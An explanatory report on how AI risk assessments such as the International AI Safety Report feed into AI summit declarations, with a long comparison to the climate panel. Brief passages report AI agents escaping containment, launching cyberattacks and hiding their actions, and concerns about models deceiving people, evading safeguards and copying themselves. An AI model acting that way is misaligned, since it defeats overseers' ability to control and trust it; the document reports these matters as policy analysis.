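# Flagship AI risk reports and their influence on summits and legislation

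## What are flagship AI risk reports, and how can their influence be traced?

Flagship AI risk reports are long public assessments of AI's capabilities and possible harms, written mainly for policymakers. Governments, the United Nations, universities, investors and AI companies all publish them. A few predate the current wave of concern about AI, but the most prominent appeared after 2023, the year of the first international summit on the risks of advanced AI. The writers hope officials will use their work, and officials sometimes cite it, but it is much harder to establish whether those citations affect what governments declare or enact.

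### Who publishes the reports

The International AI Safety Report is the best-known assessment commissioned by governments. Countries meeting at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 agreed to support it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal became its chair. An interim edition followed in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), lists 96 experts, including an Expert Advisory Panel with members from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy states. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The Crown owns the copyright, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

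Neither edition recommends specific policies. Another expert group, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened in 2024, went further in its June 2025 report, setting out principles for lawmakers to follow.

The UN has its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN scientific panel), with 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's first report came out on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Annual reports and shorter thematic briefs will follow, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, and the next annual report is due to inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly asked for work that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. Bengio co-chairs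 this panel too, alongside the journalist Maria Ressa.

The two assessments cover partly different topics. The UN scientific panel covers seven domains, including the economy, human rights and child safety. Bengio and his co-writers dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts from their 2026 edition, partly to complement the UN's work. They kept to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

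Annual surveys have no government backing. Stanford University has published the AI Index, a large collection of data on AI, since 2017. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the State of AI Report and introduced its ninth edition on 8 October 2026 in *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Each year he makes predictions and grades his earlier ones. He says much of the work is deciding what deserves the reader's attention, which is close to a definition of agenda-setting.

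Companies also issue test results with new models, policy proposals, and frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Company staff write these documents about their own products, and the company decides when to publish them unless a law sets the schedule. The independent assessments have some company input too. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts of both full editions of the International AI Safety Report, and OpenAI reviewed drafts of the second.

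### The AI summits

Since 2023, the main venue for these reports, especially the International AI Safety Report, has been a series of government meetings known as the AI summits. Each has produced a summit declaration, a negotiated, non-binding text that attending states may endorse.

- Bletchley Park, United Kingdom, 1–2 November 2023. The AI Safety Summit, which gave the International AI Safety Report its mandate.
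- Seoul, South Korea, 21–22 May 2024. The interim edition appeared in time for this meeting.
- Paris, France, 10–11 February 2025. The AI Action Summit, a few weeks after the first full edition.
- New Delhi, India, February 2026. The AI Impact Summit, in the same month as the second full edition and, as Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, pointed out, the first of the series in the Global South.

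A fifth AI summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

### Agendas and policy windows

Agenda-setting power is the ability to decide which problems governments take up and in what terms. Writers who decline to recommend policies are, at least formally, not deciding what to do about those problems, but agenda-setting power is considerable on its own. Governments can attend to only so many problems at once, and what counts as a problem depends on values as well as facts. A chatbot that writes fluent text, for example, could be described as a copyright problem, an employment problem or a national security problem. The description that prevails will largely determine which ministry handles it and which remedies people consider.

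The political scientist John Kingdon used a model of three streams to describe how subjects get onto the government's agenda. In the problem stream, journalists, campaigners and experts try to show that some condition needs government action. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions and argue over whether they would work and what they would cost, often long before anyone in power asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and the relative strength of parties and interests. The streams are connected but move at their own pace, and major change becomes possible when they come together. Kingdon called these brief opportunities policy windows.

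A report can feed the problem stream by documenting a risk. It can also feed the policy stream, even if it recommends nothing, because a chapter describing how companies test their models in effect lists things a legislator might require. It has very little influence on the third stream, politics. If Kingdon is right, the same report could matter a great deal in one year and go unread in another.

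This is awkward for scientists, who prefer to wait until the evidence is good. Bengio and his co-writers call this problem the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting also risks missing the window, since the politicians who were willing to act may be gone by the time the proof arrives.

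### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Kingdon's model explains why the moment matters, but it is less useful for explaining why officials at a given moment pick up one report and ignore another. The usual answer comes from research on environmental science. David Cash and colleagues concluded in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they strengthen the information's credibility, salience and legitimacy at the same time. Credibility is whether people find the information scientifically sound, salience is whether it bears on a decision they face, and legitimacy is whether they think the process that produced it was fair. The conclusion rested on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a study of how volcanologists issue warnings.

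An earlier working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), set out the reasoning in more detail, using cases that included water management in the United States, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, and North Atlantic fisheries. All three qualities are judgements, so one report can be credible to a minister in London and illegitimate to a minister in Nairobi. Each quality also has a threshold, so a report that does very well on two of them can still fail on the third. The paper's example is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which pursued questions that interested the scientists who wrote it rather than those the countries in the biodiversity treaty wanted answered. Its intended readers largely ignored it.

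Salience here includes timing. Cash and colleagues, citing Kingdon, noted that information can fail because it arrives too early or too late in the life of an issue.

Most officials cannot check a claim about, for example, whether a language model would help someone build a biological weapon, so they judge a report's credibility by who took part, which organisation was responsible, and whether anyone's interests seem to have influenced the result. That is one good reason for a report to open with several pages of contributors' names. People are also more willing to trust a source that others already trust, so even if a declaration cites a report without using its findings, the citation may make the next edition more credible.

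The three qualities can conflict. Involving officials helps the writers ask useful questions but can make the science look politically tainted, while excluding them risks making the report irrelevant. Widening participation makes the process fairer but may shift the subject away from what a particular reader needs. AI reports face these trade-offs too. The 2026 International AI Safety Report can probably treat each risk in more depth because of its narrower scope, but that scope probably also makes it less useful to a government whose main worries are bias or copyright. The UN scientific panel covers seven domains, so it has something for nearly every government but less room for each domain.

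One weakness of this framework is that Cash and colleagues argued for thresholds without saying where they lie. Anyone can therefore say afterwards that an ignored report lacked salience, and that explanation is hard to refute. It is better to use the three qualities to ask, in each case, which officials doubted the report, on what grounds, and whether they said so before setting it aside.

### A ladder of uptake

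Influence is hard to observe directly, but official texts can be checked for uptake, which here means traceable use of a report. Uptake varies in degree.

1. A mention. The official text names the report and does nothing further with it.
2. A verb with a temperature. Governments "note" a report, or they "welcome" it.
3. A borrowed concept. A term, category or distinction from the report appears in the official text, with or without a citation.
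4. A new body or process. Governments set up an institute, a panel or a regular meeting to act on what the report describes.
5. A legal duty. A law obliges someone to do something that the report describes.

Diplomats take the second rung seriously enough to have formally defined its wording. The draft decision *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001) defined both terms as implying neither approval nor disapproval, and the UN General Assembly adopted it on 7 September 2001. A delegation can therefore take note of a report it entirely rejects. The United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions* guide lists warmer options among the common verbs, including "notes with satisfaction", "notes with approval" and "endorses".

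The AI summits are not UN meetings, so their drafters don't have to follow UN usage. In the New Delhi text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the signatories took note of several of the summit's own initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI. That wording seems intended to avoid implying an obligation, rather than to show hostility from the host. A noncommittal verb therefore needs to be compared with the other verbs in the same document.

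The rungs measure how far a government has committed itself on paper, and a report need not reach them in order. For example, a legislature can turn a report's idea into a legal duty without ever naming the report. A report's contribution tends to be hardest to isolate at the top of the ladder, because many more people shape a statute than a declaration.

### Why a citation is weak evidence

Even when a declaration cites a report warmly and adopts its vocabulary, the officials may have made up their minds beforehand. This is especially likely with commissioned reports, since a government rarely pays for an assessment of a problem it does not already care about. In the case of the International AI Safety Report, some of the influence demonstrably ran from governments to scientists. The states at Bletchley declared that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, and Bengio and colleagues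 quote that sentence to explain why their 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks. A later declaration about frontier risks could therefore be echoing either the scientists or Bletchley.

The Seoul summit presents the same difficulty at a higher level of influence. The interim edition appeared in time for that summit, where ten countries and the EU decided to set up an international network of AI safety institutes, according to the Council of the EU's *International summits addressing artificial intelligence*. The report may not have prompted that decision, since Britain and the United States had both announced their own institutes in November 2023, six months before the interim edition was published.

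The same events can also influence both a report and a law. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published on 23 September 2026, Bengio said that AI agents from leading companies had recently escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and tried to hide what they were doing. If a parliament now passed a rule on containing AI agents and cited the next International AI Safety Report in the preamble, those incidents might have led to the rule even without the report.

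Influence is even harder to trace when the same people are involved in more than one group. The UN scientific panel's message in July 2026, that by the time evidence is clear it may be too late to act, is very close to the evidence dilemma in the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio leads both groups. Such overlap can make a report's influence look larger or smaller than it is. The Expert Advisory Panel for the report's first full edition included officials from the European AI Office and the US Department of Commerce, who could have taken an idea from a draft back to their own offices without citing it, so counting citations would miss that influence.

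Better evidence takes more digging to find, and dated drafts are the most useful kind. If a passage is added to a text after a report comes out, in wording close to the report's, the addition is hard to explain without the report's influence. Drafts can also show that an omission was already in place by a certain date. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft of the New Delhi text, circulated on 10 February 2026. It differs from the version adopted on 19 February by little more than spelling corrections and the list of endorsers, and neither version mentions the International AI Safety Report. A mention was therefore not deleted in the last nine days of negotiation, though one could have been deleted from an earlier draft.

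The next kind of evidence is statements by the people who drafted the text. A legislator can say which report a clause came from, which comparing texts cannot establish. But legislators also like to show that eminent scientists support them, so a statement is stronger evidence if it was made during drafting rather than at the signing ceremony, and stronger still if it names a particular passage.

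The third kind of evidence comes from cases where a report, or any trace of its influence, is missing. If governments without access to an assessment adopted the same idea at about the same time, the assessment was probably not necessary for the idea's adoption. If the host knew a report well and it still left no trace, its quality was evidently not enough to give it influence. New Delhi is close to this second case. India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had written a foreword to the 2026 edition, so his government can hardly have overlooked it. These comparisons are rough because there have been only four summits, each with a different host and theme, and a report's absence from one of them always has several possible explanations.

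## What did the climate panel's reports change, and does the comparison hold for AI?

People who want scientists to advise governments on AI often point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, cited it as an inspiration in October 2023 when he proposed the expert report that became the International AI Safety Report. Governments have signed three major climate agreements since the panel began work, so its history is the longest available test of what such assessments can do. But many other factors also influenced those agreements, and people who cite the panel as a model tend to leave them out.

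### How the panel makes a report

The IPCC has 195 member governments and does no research itself. Scientists assess the existing literature in three working groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (mostly cutting emissions). A synthesis report then combines their results, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*.

1. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau (the panel's elected scientific leaders) nominate experts, who draft an outline. The governments then decide whether to go ahead and agree the scope, schedule and budget.
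2. The same parties nominate authors. The Bureau chooses among them, looking for a spread of expertise, region and gender, and for a mix of newcomers and old hands.
3. The authors write a first draft. They give priority to peer-reviewed work but may use reports from governments and industry if they check the quality. Outside experts send comments.
4. The authors write a second draft, along with a first version of the summary for policymakers. Experts and governments review both. The panel eventually publishes every comment and the authors' replies.
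5. Governments comment on the final summary and then meet to endorse the report. They approve the summary line by line. They only "accept" the long report underneath it, which means agreeing that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through the text.

Few other international bodies give governments that much control over their reports. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* draws on first-hand observation of the panel's meetings between 2014 and 2022. An approval session usually lasts a week. When a delegate objects to a sentence, the authors defend it or offer another wording. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they may huddle with the authors. If many are, the chair sends them to a contact group led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. These groups sometimes meet for days. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak about it any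 more.

If no wording works, the panel can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or it can delete the sentence. Deleting a finding is easier for delegates than rewriting it against the authors' wishes, which would cause a scandal that hurt the whole panel. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalled that delegates came close to removing a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report, and became more cooperative only when the authors threatened to resign. So the procedure is fairly good at preventing false statements but much less good at preventing omissions.

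Governments also shape a report long before that final week. Oil-producing countries have opposed the words "fossil fuel" in outlines. Authors who expect objections sometimes soften a sentence in advance, and this influence is very hard to see from outside.

### From the first report to net zero

The climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992. But the idea of a treaty was older than the report, because the panel's founding mandate already called for elements that a future climate convention might include, as Bommasani (2025) recalls in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. The report's content is still consistent with it having led to the convention. It stated with certainty that human emissions were increasing the concentration of greenhouse gases, and it projected about 0.3 °C of warming per decade if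 nothing changed.

The science of 1990 was also weaker than people now tend to remember. The panel estimated that the world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6 °C, but this was about the size of natural variation, so it could not attribute the warming to human activity. Governments signed the convention anyway, relying on a well-understood mechanism and a projection. This is probably the best precedent from climate policy for acting under what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma.

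The second assessment, in 1995, went further, concluding that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." The Kyoto Protocol followed two years later, with binding emission targets for developed countries. It is hard to credit the report for the protocol, because governments had agreed in Berlin in the spring of 1995, months before the report appeared, to negotiate stronger commitments. The new finding presumably helped the negotiators who wanted strict targets, but it had much less effect in Washington. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining a treaty that set targets for rich countries and none for developing ones, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. In Kingdon's terms, the report strengthened the problem stream but barely changed the politics stream.

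The case for real influence is stronger for the later reports. Analysts credit the fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, with informing the Paris Agreement's goal of holding warming well below 2 °C and trying for 1.5 °C, according to *Q&A*, an explainer from the climate news site Carbon Brief (Keating, 2026). At the Paris conference in 2015, governments asked the panel for a special report on 1.5 °C of warming. Few researchers had studied how to reach that limit, so the request led to new research as well as a report.

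The climate panel's October 2018 report included a finding that was easy to remember. To keep warming to about 1.5 °C, the world would have to reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions, putting no more into the air than it takes out, around 2050. Over the next few years, governments adopted net-zero targets faster than any earlier major climate norm.

Political scientists who have traced the spread of these targets treat the 2018 report as a tipping point. They also give a good deal of credit to campaigners, particularly the Lionesses, an informal network of mostly female negotiators and advocates formed in 2013. The Paris Agreement had already called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. The report added a date, in a summary that every government in the room had approved. *Politics of Approval*, a study of how governments contest the panel's texts,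 describes how approved sentences are repeated in ministers' speeches, press coverage and official reports. The date then proved hard to change. Participants surveyed at the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow strongly preferred to keep a stable target, even if new science came in.

None of this has yet brought global emissions down, and the panel has had limited success in changing the national policies that countries adopt under the Paris Agreement. Its power has mainly been to set the agenda, since its reports have affected the goals governments announce far more than what they do to reach them.

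### Welcoming or noting the 1.5 °C report

In December 2018, two months after governments had approved the summary, they met again at the annual climate conference in Katowice, Poland. Many delegations wanted the conference to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused and would agree only to "note" it, which the UN defines as neither approval nor disapproval. According to De Pryck, they feared that other countries would use the report to call for stricter action. The United States had already had a statement put into the minutes of the approval session that approving the summary did not mean endorsing all its findings.

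The conference ended by welcoming the report's "timely completion" and inviting countries to use its information. This was wording that every country could accept.

Line-by-line approval is useful even though a government can agree to each sentence in October and decline to welcome the report in December, because delegates in the climate negotiations generally treat approved sentences as settled. The dispute at Katowice was over the verb "welcome", and net-zero targets spread anyway. In this case at least, the warmth of the wording did not predict later uptake well, which is a reason for caution in reading the verbs of AI summit declarations.

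### The dispute over the next assessment

The climate panel's seventh assessment began in July 2023, but governments still have not agreed when its three working group reports will come out. Under the Paris Agreement, countries periodically review their collective progress in a "global stocktake", which is meant to guide their next national targets. The second one is due to finish at the climate conference in late 2028. Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports before then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that they say a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, lighten the burden of reviewing drafts and let more countries take part.

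At a meeting in Lima in late October 2025, delegates considered a compromise that would move the last two approval sessions back by a month or two and lengthen the review periods. According to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, several emerging economies spoke against it, and Russia objected that aligning the panel's work with the UN climate convention would send a "negative signal". In Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timeline (Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, 2026). They did produce four options, which Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

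| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Bomzan, who writes for the advocacy group Third World Network, also points out that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. So even the fastest option would get only the physical science report to the experts in time. The other two reports would reach the ministers at the end of the year.

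The governments met again online in the first days of December 2026. They agreed a partial budget for 2027, without which the panel would have had to curtail much of its work, and postponed the decision on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief reported that the panel's chair, Jim Skea, had said it could publish everything by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. Either the panel will miss the 2028 date, or the schedule had more slack than Skea indicated. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the panel's upbeat press release "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

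Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the resistance is about fairness. Saudi Arabia and Russia depend largely on oil and gas, and late reports would suit them. But more than 30 African governments warned before the December meeting that poor electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part. In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. Because the panel works by consensus, either kind of objection can stop a decision. Both the countries blocking a date and those demanding one seem to think the timing matters. Provost (2019) argues from the panel's history that a report's timing can influence negotiations.

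### Does the procedure make reports too cautious?

In 2013, Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* that the panel tends to understate climate change, although climate sceptics often accuse it of alarmism. They found that the panel's physical science reports had underpredicted at least some of the main effects of warming and had overpredicted less often. They suspected that the cause was scientists' professional habits, such as restraint, scepticism and a dislike of sounding emotional.

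The need for consensus may add to this. Authors agree most easily on expected outcomes with numbers attached, so extreme possibilities tend to get less space than policymakers need, a criticism Bommasani repeats from earlier writers about the panel. Governments also apply pressure during approval. In 2014, delegates fought over a chart of emissions by countries' income group and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both bore on the coming Paris negotiations. Some authors complained afterwards that policymakers had in effect written the summary meant for them.

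Anyone designing a panel for AI should treat these causes separately. Dropping line-by-line approval would stop delegates from deleting charts, but it would not make scientists less cautious or reduce the pressure to settle on what a hundred authors can all sign.

Defenders of the procedure say that approval commits governments to the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the panel's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". De Pryck agrees that approval is one of the main reasons policymakers regard the panel as legitimate, and notes that campaigners now use the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits. The United States' disclaimer of 2018 shows that approval does not always commit a government to the findings. Still, a government will find it harder to dismiss a sentence it approved than a bolder one its officials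 never saw. Approval gives up some credibility among scientists for legitimacy among governments, two of the qualities that Cash and colleagues described. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether readers doubt a report's credibility or its legitimacy.

### Where the comparison with AI strains

The most obvious difference is speed. The seventh climate assessment began four months before the Bletchley summit. When its first report appears, in spring 2028 at the earliest, governments will have held five AI summits, if the Geneva meeting goes ahead as planned. Critics call the 2028 schedule rushed because it gives the authors, whom the panel selected in August 2025, less than three years. An AI report that took three years to write would mostly describe models no longer in use. Annual AI reports avoid that problem, but one year leaves little time for two rounds of review and a week of line-by-line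 argument. If governments also had to agree on the publication date, a handful of them could delay an AI report through several generations of models.

The climate panel also had a much longer scientific record to draw on. By 1990 scientists had been measuring carbon dioxide in the air continuously for three decades, and the basic physics was much older. The general-purpose AI models that worry governments are only a few years old, and researchers still disagree about how to test them. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that most specialists regard evaluations, the tests that companies and government institutes run on models, as an immature science. Rewording a prompt can significantly change a score. Even a reliable score can be hard to interpret, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice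 make a weapon.

The climate panel was able to report despite limited evidence. In 1990 it could not yet attribute warming to humans, and it had few studies of 1.5 °C to work from when governments asked about it. But it had an agreed mechanism for warming and an agreed unit for measuring it. Climate negotiators may argue over 1.5 or 2 degrees, but they agree on what a degree is. The proposals for AI treaties that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would regulate models above some amount of training computation, but the suggested thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of ten thousand. Some researchers doubt that computation is a good measure of risk. Experts also disagree about where AI is heading, with some expecting it to replace all human labour within a few years and others regarding it as an important but normal technology. They disagree most about extreme risks, where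 the consensus method already has a poor reputation.

Perhaps the deepest difference is who holds the evidence. Anyone with the right instrument can measure the air, but AI companies hold the most capable models, the data used to train them, many of the tests and nearly all the records of how people use them. Bommasani notes that there is still very little evidence even on what people use these models for, although NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, received over 25,000 papers in 2025. The climate panel's rules allow authors to supplement the published literature with industry reports, but an AI panel may have to rely mainly on such reports. Companies would then have the power to keep findings out of an assessment by withholding evidence, somewhat as governments can keep them out in an approval session. Governments could reduce that power by requiring disclosure, but an assessment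 panel cannot do so on its own authority.

Part of the comparison holds for AI. In both fields, governments commissioned assessments of problems they already cared about and told the authors not to prescribe policy. Mahony argues in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* that the climate panel has never found a fixed line between being relevant to policy and prescribing it, and that its authors and governments have had to renegotiate that line as the science and politics changed. Those who write AI reports should expect to renegotiate it too.

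### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) argued that no single process could assess AI's risks on its own. The paper came from researchers convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and the Oxford Martin School at the University of Oxford. It proposed that the UN run a broad assessment over several years with deep involvement from member states, much as the IPCC does, and that independent scientists separately produce a faster, narrower report each year on the risks of advanced AI. This would divide the climate panel's two strengths between two bodies. Governments have ended up with something fairly close to this arrangement in the UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report, though the UN panel is made up of experts rather than governments and reports every year.

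Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who also worked on the International AI Safety Report, wrote his 2025 proposal before the UN panel existed. He distinguishes producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. Many people produce evidence, and he regards the International AI Safety Report as the best available attempt at synthesis, but he argues that nobody has a proper process for forming a consensus. He thinks the NeurIPS conference should provide one, because it drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024 and has a standing among scientists that the AI summits lack. He suggests starting with three trials that need few resources: a standing working group, a special track for papers that try to build consensus, and public debates with surveys of attendees before and after the conference.

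His proposed subjects are sensibly modest. The EU's AI Act tells companies to evaluate their riskiest models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", and a conference could say which tests qualify and which thresholds are reasonable for deciding which developers a law covers. Researchers who can't agree on the size of a risk may still agree on how to measure it. His example is from the International AI Safety Report, which found broad agreement that people should judge openly released models by the *extra* risk they add, even though experts disagree about how large that is.

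The proposal has two weak points. The first, which Bommasani concedes, is that NeurIPS has close ties to the AI industry through its attendees, leadership and funding. He believes the organisers could manage this as they already manage conflicts of interest in reviewing papers, but that seems optimistic when the subject is which tests the law should impose on the conference's sponsors. The second is that the proposal leaves out governments. Bommasani borrows the climate panel's careful selection of authors and its standard vocabulary for uncertainty, and he admires how government approval gives the panel's summaries force in negotiations. But ministers would not have approved a NeurIPS consensus, so they could later disown it without awkwardness.

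Scholefield and colleagues treat scientific consensus as one of several supports for a treaty, alongside standards, auditing, verification and incentives, and they would not wait for it to be complete. They want governments to agree now that models above a computation threshold need strict oversight, to let national AI safety institutes pause development, and to adapt the rules as research continues. Governments did something similar in 1992, when they signed the climate convention before scientists could show that the problem had begun. But the convention set no binding targets for cutting emissions, and governments took five more years to agree on the first ones.

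## What have AI summit declarations taken from the International AI Safety Report?

AI summit declarations show very little influence from the International AI Safety Report, although an edition has come out shortly before every summit since the first. Two of the Seoul texts name the report, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration does. Governments do not approve the report line by line, as they do the climate panel's summaries, so the declarations are the closest counterpart to those summaries.

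On the ladder of uptake, no summit text gets clearly past rung 2, a verb such as "note" or "welcome".

| Text | Date | Endorsers | Use of the report | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries, EU | None (no report yet) | – |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries, EU | Not named outside the annex | – |
| Seoul Statement of Intent (the annex) | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries, EU | Named as an assessment to guide policy | 2, warm |
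| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries, EU | "Note the publication" | 2, cool |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | Not named | – |
| New Delhi Declaration | 19 February 2026 | 90 countries, EU, a UN agricultural fund | Not named | – |

### Bletchley: governments ask for a report

The Bletchley signatories agreed their declaration on 1 November 2023, the day before Britain commissioned the report. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) set an agenda that included "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of AI safety risks. Britain commissioned the report as chair in a separate statement, the UK Government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Under the statement's terms, the writers would summarise existing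 research on frontier AI and publish before the next summit. Britain wanted the result to inform domestic policy as well as international talks.

Every country present "welcomed" the plan for the report, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). No later summit document uses as warm a verb about the report. But the summary is the host's own account, which the other governments did not negotiate, and the report did not yet exist.

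The Bletchley signatories more likely drew what they said about risk from *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper that the UK Government published on 25 October, a week before the summit. The paper described the state of the technology and explored how it might develop. The signatories worried mainly about deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and Britain shared these worries. Since the same government wrote the paper and hosted the negotiations, the paper may only have made public what British officials were already proposing to other delegations.

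Some participants at Bletchley had different priorities and suggested that AI's wider effects on society might be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality, according to the chair's summary. Participants agreed that governments could work on frontier risks and existing harms at the same time, which allowed each later summit host to choose which to emphasise.

### Seoul: the high point

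Governments adopted three texts at Seoul in May 2024, all of which appear in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In their declaration, the leaders said they looked forward to a report from the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, but they did not name the International AI Safety Report.

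The report appears instead in the annex, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In it, the leaders of ten countries and the EU declared that they meant to "leverage and promote" the scientific understanding provided by assessments such as the International AI Safety Report, in order "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". This is the strongest statement any government has made about the report at a summit, but it is only an intention, and "where appropriate" lets each government decide when it applies.

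Ministers from 27 countries and the EU met the next day and were less enthusiastic. They wrote that they "note the publication" of the interim edition and its work towards a shared understanding of frontier risks. They used stronger language elsewhere in the statement, where they "commend" the Korean and British co-chairs and "welcome" efforts to retrain workers. They noted the report's publication rather than its findings, much as climate negotiators at Katowice had welcomed only the "timely completion" of the 1.5 °C report. They were warmer about future work, resolving to collaborate on further evidence-based reports on AI risk and saying they looked forward to the final edition before the Paris summit.

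One reason for the difference may be the size of the group. The ten countries behind the Statement of Intent were all wealthy, and most had an AI safety institute or plans for one. The ministers also needed wording that India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia would accept. Even so, three Bletchley signatories (Brazil, China and Ireland) did not sign the ministers' statement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China did not rule out taking part in future and later signed in Paris.

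### Did the declarations borrow the report's risk categories?

A third form of influence is a borrowed concept, which governments can use without naming the report. The International AI Safety Report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning those that come from wide use across society. Neither "malfunction" nor "systemic" occurs in any of the declarations and statements that governments adopted at the four summits.

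Where the summit declarations and the International AI Safety Report do resemble each other, the declarations probably influenced the report. The Bletchley Declaration separated "intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control" before anyone began writing the report, which makes a very similar distinction between malicious use and malfunctions.

The Seoul ministerial statement is the summit declaration most likely to have borrowed from the report. It described severe risks in much more detail than the Bletchley declaration had. The ministers were concerned that a model could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or could escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. The report's interim edition covers these risks and came out just before the summit. But *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*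 (Kraus, 2025) describes a code of conduct for AI developers, produced by the G7 countries in 2023, that includes testing for biological threats and for models that replicate themselves. The leaders at Seoul promised to support putting that code into practice, so the ministers did not need the interim edition to arrive at their list.

The ministers also came close to stating the evidence dilemma. They wanted more empirical data on certain risks, but also "proactive measures" against capabilities that could cause severe harm. The first full edition of the report, which discusses the dilemma at greater length, came out eight months later. Scientists and officials may well have reached the idea separately, since governments have argued about precaution in other fields for decades. The ministers' passage is therefore poor evidence that the scientists were leading the officials.

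### Paris: a joint foreword and no mention

The Paris case is odd because the French government had publicly backed the report. The January 2025 edition opens with a joint British and French foreword that describes it as a foundation for "important discussions" at the Paris summit. France had also signed the Seoul Statement of Intent nine months before the summit.

The Paris statement, published in full by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), does not name the report. The signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and "note" the voluntary commitments companies made there. They describe only information integrity as being at risk. Ministers at Seoul had planned to develop proposals before the Paris summit on when a model's risks become severe enough to need action, but the Paris statement contains none.

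The signatories still wanted scientific advice. They reaffirmed their commitment to set up the UN scientific panel, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and supported a network of observatories to study AI and jobs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) had predicted that some of the work on a climate-style assessment would move to the UN, because states had agreed a Global Digital Compact there in September 2024. In Paris, governments gave the UN panel the kind of endorsement that the International AI Safety Report had received at Seoul.

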